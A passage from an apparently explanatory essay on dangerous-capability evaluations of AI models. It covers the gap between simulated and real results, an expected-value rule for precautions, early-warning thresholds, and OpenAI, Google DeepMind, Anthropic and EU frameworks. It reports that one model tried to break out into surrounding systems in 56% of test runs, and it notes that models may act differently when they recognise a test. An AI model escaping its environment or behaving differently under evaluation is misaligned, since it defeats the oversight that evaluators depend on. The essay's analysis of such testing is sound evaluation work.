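One objection to using robotics as a guide is that engineers often train robots in the same simulator they test them in, whereas a language model has usually had no practice in a mock company network. The model's success in simulation should therefore carry over better to the real world.

The objection is right about one cause of the reality gap, as the results from OpenAI's robot hand showed. But evaluators should not discount a hacking score by the same amount that the hand's performance dropped.

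Systems can do much better or worse in a simulator than in the real world, even if they have never trained in it. Sliding in Habitat inflated the score of a policy that had never trained with sliding, and SimFoundry badly understated what a robot arm trained on real recordings could do. The customer-service results are more relevant because they involve language models, and they also showed errors in both directions.

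The objection is also becoming less true. Companies now train agents by trial and error in simulated computing environments, and in 2026 OpenAI delayed some of its larger training runs until it had made those environments more secure. A model may have practised on tasks much like those in a test, or even seen the answers. Because of this concern, OpenAI assembled newer software flaws for testing Astra, and Seshadri and colleagues chose the older GPT-4o partly because newer models might have seen the benchmark.

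The robotics results therefore can't be used to work out how much to discount an AI model's score, but they do support checking for consequences the simulation leaves out, testing under several conditions and comparing the results with reality. Language models, unlike robots, also need to be checked for whether they behave differently when they recognise a test.

### When to act on a low probability

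A precaution can be worth taking even if the model probably lacks the dangerous ability. The basic rule is to act when the probability of the loss times its size exceeds the cost of the precaution. Few precautions work perfectly, and ability does not always lead to harm, so a more realistic version is

$$p \times h \times L \times r > C$$

where *p* is the chance that the model has the ability, *h* is the chance that harm follows if it does, *L* is the size of the loss, *r* is the share of the expected loss that the precaution prevents and *C* is its cost.

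In the invented example, suppose a successful attack would cost $10 billion, and there is a 5% chance of one if the company releases an able model without extra protection. Protection costs $30 million and halves the expected loss. It would therefore save an average of $250 million if the model is able and nothing otherwise, so it is worth buying when *p* is above 12%.

| What the evaluator knows | Chance that the model is able | Expected saving | Worth $30 million? |
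|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 20% | $50 million | Yes |
| Passed the undefended range | 32% | $81 million | Yes |
| Failed after poor elicitation | 17% | $42 million | Yes |
| Failed after good elicitation | 2% | $6 million | No |

The company should buy the protection before running any test, and the only result in the table that would change that decision is a failure after good elicitation. When a precaution is cheap compared with the possible loss, testers should therefore put most of their effort into making sure a failure can be believed. A pass matters more when the precaution is expensive. If the protection cost $100 million, it would be worth buying only if the probability of danger were above 40%, and of the results so far, only a pass on the defended range would justify it.

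### The case for testing in the real world first

Critics can fairly say that this reasoning justifies almost any precaution. If the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it outweighs the burden of the precaution, and both the loss and the probability are often guesses. Uuk and colleagues, who favour precaution, accept that a society could exhaust its resources guarding against every risk someone can imagine. They advise regulators not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence.

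Precautions can also do harm. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to slow or stop some legitimate security work, and at first limited its most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. If attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, restricting defenders' access could increase the damage, which would make *r* negative.

The biology studies also support the critics, because a government that acted only on the computer results would have overestimated how much 2025 models helped novices in a laboratory.

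Waiting for a real test makes the most sense when the test is quick and safe, as it is for a robot arm. It makes much less sense for laboratory trials, because companies release new models faster than researchers can finish a trial. Waiting then means accepting the risk from every model released in the meantime, and a company can't recall a model that anyone can download.

The evidence needed also depends on whether the precaution is reversible. Restricting access for a month does little harm if the concern turns out to be false, but a permanent ban could do much more and needs better evidence. A temporary restriction should come with a plan for the tests that would justify lifting it, or it may become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

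OpenAI's treatment of Astra combined the two approaches. While OpenAI was still investigating whether the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking, it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. Within a month, further testing confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. The early precautions look sensible in hindsight, but this one case doesn't show how often such suspicions are right.

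### Safety margins

Engineers often allow for uncertainty by adding a safety factor, for example by designing a beam to carry twice the expected load. Doubling a simulated score before deciding whether a model is safe would not always give similar protection, because a score of zero would stay zero. The robot policy Open-π0 failed every simulated trial but nearly always succeeded on the real robot.

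Evaluators would get more warning by setting the alarm at an easier task or at partial success. If they worry that a model could take over an industrial plant, they could raise the alarm when it gets halfway through the simulated exercise. Mythos Preview went from failing the Cooling Tower exercise to finishing it within about two months, so an alarm set at complete success would have given almost no warning.

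Google DeepMind (2024) adopted this idea in the first version of its safety framework. It planned to use "early warning evaluations" to alert the company as a model approached a critical level of ability, and to run them often enough to leave time to respond. When models improve faster, a wider margin or more frequent tests are needed.

### Rules in Europe and at the AI companies

The EU code of practice comes closest to making the quality of simulated evidence a formal requirement, because it expects evaluations to have external validity. It also lists loss of control among the four risks that companies must assess, along with hacking, weapons such as pathogens, and harmful manipulation. These rules are awkward together because, if companies had to meet the standard that Uuk and colleagues used, none of the 19 studies would be good enough. Documenting how a test differs from reality is much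 easier, but it leaves the company to decide what the differences mean.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with the code, adds "appropriate safety margins" to its decisions, for example by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule it out. It doesn't specify how large a margin should be or how low a probability must be to count as ruling something out. Two evaluators who both estimate a 2% chance that a model has an ability could therefore disagree about whether the ability has been ruled out.

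Under the same framework, a low score on some automated tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not establish it. This matches the worked example for a well-elicited test that is easier than reality. The rule does not hold for a test that is too hard, where a high score is strong evidence of the ability and a low score is only weak evidence against it.

OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* describes two stages of testing. Cheap automated tests come first, with pass marks set in advance. "Deep dives", such as expert attacks or laboratory studies, then check what the automated tests found. An internal safety group makes a recommendation based on all the evidence, and the company's leaders decide. If a model stays below the pass marks, the group may conclude that it lacks the ability and recommend no further action. This is the riskiest part of the process, because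 a model could score low only because the tests failed to bring out its full ability, and that score could end the investigation. OpenAI does plan occasional deep dives to check the automated tests, which should reduce that risk if it also runs them on models with low scores.

The framework requires protections before release for a model with "High" ability, and also during development for one with "Critical" ability. The 2025 version also required OpenAI to halt development of a "Critical" model until it had specified good enough protections. Because Astra was rated "Critical", OpenAI delayed parts of its development in 2026 and strengthened its protections, then judged the model safe enough and released it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported restrictions on who could use its strongest features.

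OpenAI's case for releasing Astra also depended on simulated results, and evidence of safety deserves the same scrutiny as evidence of danger. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. When people tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are large improvements, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried five times would succeed at least once 36% of the time. Monitoring should catch some of those attempts, and the real figure depends on whether attackers are more inventive than the testers.

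Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still relies on critical capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes adding broader assessments to the early-warning tests, including an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable. The company applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it also added a new type of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the change but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

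Anthropic's approach has changed the most. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that the company's first policy matched levels of ability with required protections. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put those protections in place in time. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the company publish Risk Reports and sets rules for external reviewers. Since April, according to Anthropic's record of changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review and must approve the choice of reviewers.

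In a report, a company can explain why a simulated result deserves more or less weight, which a fixed pass mark doesn't allow. The company also has more room to argue for the conclusion it prefers. Outside reviewers can guard against that only if they see the transcripts, the token budgets and the failed attempts at elicitation, because these determine how much weight a pass or a failure deserves.
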